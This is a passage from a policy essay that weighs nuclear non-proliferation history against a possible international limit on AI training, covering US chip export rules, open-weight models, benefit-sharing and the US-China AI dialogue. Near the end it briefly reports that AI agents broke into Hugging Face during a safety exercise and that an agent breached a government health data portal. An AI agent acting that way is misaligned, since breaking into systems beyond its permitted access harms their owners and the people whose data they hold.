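How much France would give up depends on whether the limit also binds the United States and China. If those two could go on training while everyone else stopped, as the NPT let five states keep their bombs, France would have to rely on foreign companies for a technology that much of its economy may come to use. West Germany could give up the bomb and keep its reactors, but AI's civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate, because a model that writes good software may also be good at breaking into computers. If the United States and China accepted the same limit, France would give up much less, since neither would move further ahead of it.

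The nuclear levers worked on states other than the superpowers. Nobody used fuel, credit or protection to make the United States or the Soviet Union disarm, and Article VI was too weak to force them to. The history of why states joined the NPT is therefore of little help in getting Washington and Beijing to limit themselves, though it is more useful for dealing with the countries that might follow them.

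### Chips and the American export rules

Suppliers could press Italy because it needed regular deliveries of fuel and could not easily buy elsewhere. The supply of advanced chips is also concentrated. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI. TSMC makes them in Taiwan and relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States has had to coordinate its chip controls with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. That is fewer governments than first met in London to discuss nuclear exports, and all four depend to some degree on American protection.

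American policy has been less stable than the supply chain. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The formal repeal came only in November 2026, though people often call the May announcement the repeal.

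Controls on China outlasted the Diffusion Rule, though in a looser form. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, stopped refusing licences for certain chips by default and began to judge applications case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One condition in the text filed with the Federal Register caps a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it ships to customers in the United States. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese buyers can get this way.

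The Gulf states also need licences, and they show how conditions on supply can influence a third state. G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the government, agreed under American pressure to phase out Chinese hardware, and in 2024 Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or the equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi company, subject to security and reporting requirements. The Emirates' position is in some ways similar to Italy's in 1975, with large plans but no domestic source of what they most need to carry them out.

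Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently get around the controls by renting time on those chips in data centres elsewhere. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sales to those four countries and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American-owned customers. The rule also carries a threat that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

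So the United States attaches conditions to what it supplies, but they are meant to keep computing power from China. The conditions don't require the Emirates or Malaysia to limit the models they train themselves or to join any agreement.

### A chip keeps working after a cut-off

A power company has to keep buying reactor fuel, although it can stockpile some, whereas a chip works for years after delivery. Suppose a country adds 100 units of computing power a year and each unit lasts five years, so it has 500 when its supplier cuts it off. A year later it still has 400, enough to keep most of its services running. But if its competitors also had 500 and double their computing power every year, the country has 40 per cent as much as they do after one year and 15 per cent after two. With these invented numbers, a cut-off does little harm to a government that wants to keep its present services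 and a great deal to one that wants to train frontier models.

The November rule tries to extend American control to chips that are already abroad. Installed chips can need a new authorisation if a data centre starts using them for restricted customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. But an operator that ignores this still has working chips. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", so they mainly risk losing future deliveries.

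The legal basis is also uncertain, because a court might decide that BIS needed new legislation to regulate the sale of computing capacity as a service. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that such sales fell outside its rules, and it supported a bill to give it authority over them.

Cloud access is much more like fuel. A provider can end it the same day, and the customer has nothing to stockpile. The same is true of a model such as ChatGPT, which runs on servers OpenAI controls. But a supplier can threaten to cut off only a country it still serves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already excluded China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from their models in January 2025, so they can no longer threaten those four countries with a cutoff.

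### What a four-month lag does to denial

How much a government would mind losing American models depends on what it could use instead. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's capability index, that gap was about the size of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

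The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also acknowledges that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because outside companies that host open models may run them badly. Even with a lag of eight months, a government cut off from American models could switch to an open model about as good as those it had been using eight months earlier. Cutting off access to models is therefore a far weaker threat than cutting off reactor fuel, which has no comparable substitute.

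Withholding chips is more effective, because the agreement would limit training, and training a frontier model takes far more chips than running an open one. A government without enough chips could still use AI that others had built, but it would struggle to build a rival model.

The lag also makes it harder for the agreement to achieve its purpose. If a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, an open one may have it within a year, unless the developers of open models accept the same limits. The best open model on Epoch's cyber index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. China could therefore undo other suppliers' restrictions, much as France could have done among the nuclear exporters in 1975. One difference is that nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it.

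### Resentment, rival suppliers and domestic computing

Threats over chips have already had some of the effects that critics of coercion expect. Protests from allied governments probably helped to end the Diffusion Rule. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Unlike Italy in its dealings with Canada, China has something to withhold in return. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

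Huawei is also a rival supplier, and its Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Ascend chips risked violating American export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The warning suggests that American officials thought some companies were tempted to use the chips.

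The third worry is that customers will hedge by building their own computing industry. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips. He thought they were "probably many years behind". Bessent had reason to play down what China could do without American chips, since his department had directed the writing of the new rule. Smaller countries cannot copy a whole chip industry, but they can buy more chips than they need while sales are still open. A national computing centre looks the same whether its owner is hedging or just wants to help local companies.

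Coercion might still work. South Korea and Taiwan resented American pressure and kept their nuclear options open for years, but neither has built a bomb. Pressure over chips seems most promising against a state such as the United Arab Emirates, which wants frontier models, makes no advanced chips and would have to settle for Huawei's if it lost access to American ones. Threats would be unnecessary against a state such as Fiji, which has no frontier AI program. China may be able to wait until its own chips are good enough, and every new restriction gives it more reason to develop them quickly.

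### Benefits that would have to be new

North Korea joined the NPT to get reactors it could not have got otherwise. An AI agreement would also need to offer a benefit that states could not get without joining.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries by January 2025. If American companies now made access depend on joining an AI agreement, they would be threatening to take away something their customers already had, which is coercion rather than inducement. Dennis and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty when they warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway. They list three things that governments and companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. These differ in how easily the giver can stop providing them and in how much capability they spread.

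| Benefit | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it help the recipient build advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, data and training for engineers | Hardly, once delivered | Yes |
| Use of a model on the provider's servers | At once | A little |
| Open model weights | No | Yes |
| A share of profits or tax revenue | Before each payment | Only if the recipient spends it on AI |

The last column shows the case against relying on benefits. The most attractive benefits spread the ability the agreement is meant to limit, as Canada's research reactor did in India. The safest benefit is access to a model on a server someone else controls, but recipients have good reason to distrust that offer. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that had counted on such help could end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdrew it.

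Sharing technology could also speed up a race. A promise of money makes falling behind less harmful, so a government may be content not to compete. But if a leading state shares its technology, a follower's chance of catching up may rise from 5 per cent to 30 per cent, and it may decide to try. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which this happens, and they want any offer to include monitoring.

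They also suggest that the United States could propose an AI version of "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's programme of civilian nuclear help, and say that similar "Grand Bargain" agreements have succeeded elsewhere. The nuclear record only modestly supports this, since the bargain alone was probably enough to persuade Mexico to join the treaty, but not West Germany or Italy.

AI benefits would probably sort states in the same way. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that billions of people may miss out on AI's benefits, so cheap computing power or help with digital infrastructure could mean a lot to Lesotho. If Lesotho signed, an agreement would look less like a rich countries' club, but the number of states that might build frontier models would not fall. France and the United Arab Emirates are unlikely to give up national industries for a share of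 someone else's revenue. They might give up more for a real say in a joint international laboratory, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* mentions as another possible incentive.

Another problem is that the two likely donors, China and the United States, are rivals. China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists shared benefits among its principles, and in 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that this rivalry strongly affects who gets AI's benefits. While both are seeking other countries' support, a government can accept help from each without promising either anything about its own models.

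### Allies and a protector that isn't asking

Alliance pressure was most likely to work when the protector's weapons could substitute for the ally's own, and when the protector threatened to withhold something it could withhold without seriously harming itself. American nuclear weapons can protect Japan about as well as Japanese ones would, if Japan trusts the United States to use them. American AI could replace Japanese AI in some military tasks, and Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing systems for defence against cyberattacks. But much of what Japan hopes to get from AI is economic, and a security guarantee would not make up for the lack of an AI industry.

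Washington has already used its influence with allies to restrict sales to China. The Netherlands and Japan lost customers as a result, but a training limit would require them to restrict their own AI development. A threat to withdraw American troops over such a limit would be no more credible than it was in West Germany. Hints about withholding chips would be more credible, but they could backfire as the troop scare of 1956 did, by convincing allies that they need their own models and computing centres.

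In any case, the United States is not asking its allies to accept such a limit. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (The administration prefers to call AI "SI", for superintelligence.) An ally that wanted to stay out of an agreement could quote him, as Japanese opponents of the NPT made use of Nixon.

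### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and the Soviet Union began to jointly press other states not to acquire nuclear weapons once each concluded that its allies' having them did it more harm than good, and expected the other to show restraint too. It is not clear that either condition holds for AI.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, called it a dialogue on AI, covering risks and benefits, in *Urgent* (2026). According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

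On 10 November Bessent, who leads the American side, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet). Less than a week later his own department's chip rule came out, which BIS (2026) described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

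Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement included this, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News (2026).

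Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be near the most that relations allow, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

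Neither the United States nor China has announced any commitment to restrain a third state. Both may fear an accident or an attack by criminals, but they have not yet agreed on a common policy, and they are competing to supply the same countries. The United States treats Chinese computing centres in Malaysia as a danger. China opposes the rule aimed at those centres and has no obvious reason to help enforce it.

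West Germany, which Moscow needed Washington to restrain, also has no obvious counterpart in AI. No third country's AI seems to frighten Beijing nearly as much as American AI does, or to worry Washington as much as China's does.

A shock might change this, as the French and Chinese tests did in the 1960s. The incidents so far, however, are reasons for the United States to control its own companies. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Both governments would have a better reason to act against others if investigators traced a grave incident to a third country's laboratory or to criminals using an open model.

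### Norms and people with something to lose

In Sweden, Australia and Japan, people inside the country wanted the NPT for their own reasons, and an election or a change of leader sometimes let them win. Opponents of the bomb could also point to Hiroshima, and they had a fairly clear line to defend. Governments have not yet accepted such a line for AI.

Human control over military decisions comes closest. Xi has publicly endorsed human control of AI, and Trump has endorsed it for the military, according to Bessent. But endorsing it commits them to very little while nobody has defined it, and human control would not limit how powerful a model anyone trains.

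Some politicians want much more, such as Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman who called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. One member's support carries much less weight than a governing party's, though the Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections. Congress wrote nuclear sanctions into law in the 1970s, so US policy may not always follow the president's view.

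Businesses could support or oppose an agreement. Japan's nuclear companies came to support ratification because they needed foreign fuel. Chip companies, though, make money by selling more chips, and industry opposed the Diffusion Rule. Data-centre operators in countries such as Malaysia are more like the Japanese companies, since they need more American chips and now have to know who their customers are to get them. Shortly before the November rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors checking a limit on training would want much the same records, though he did not present the requirement as AI arms control.
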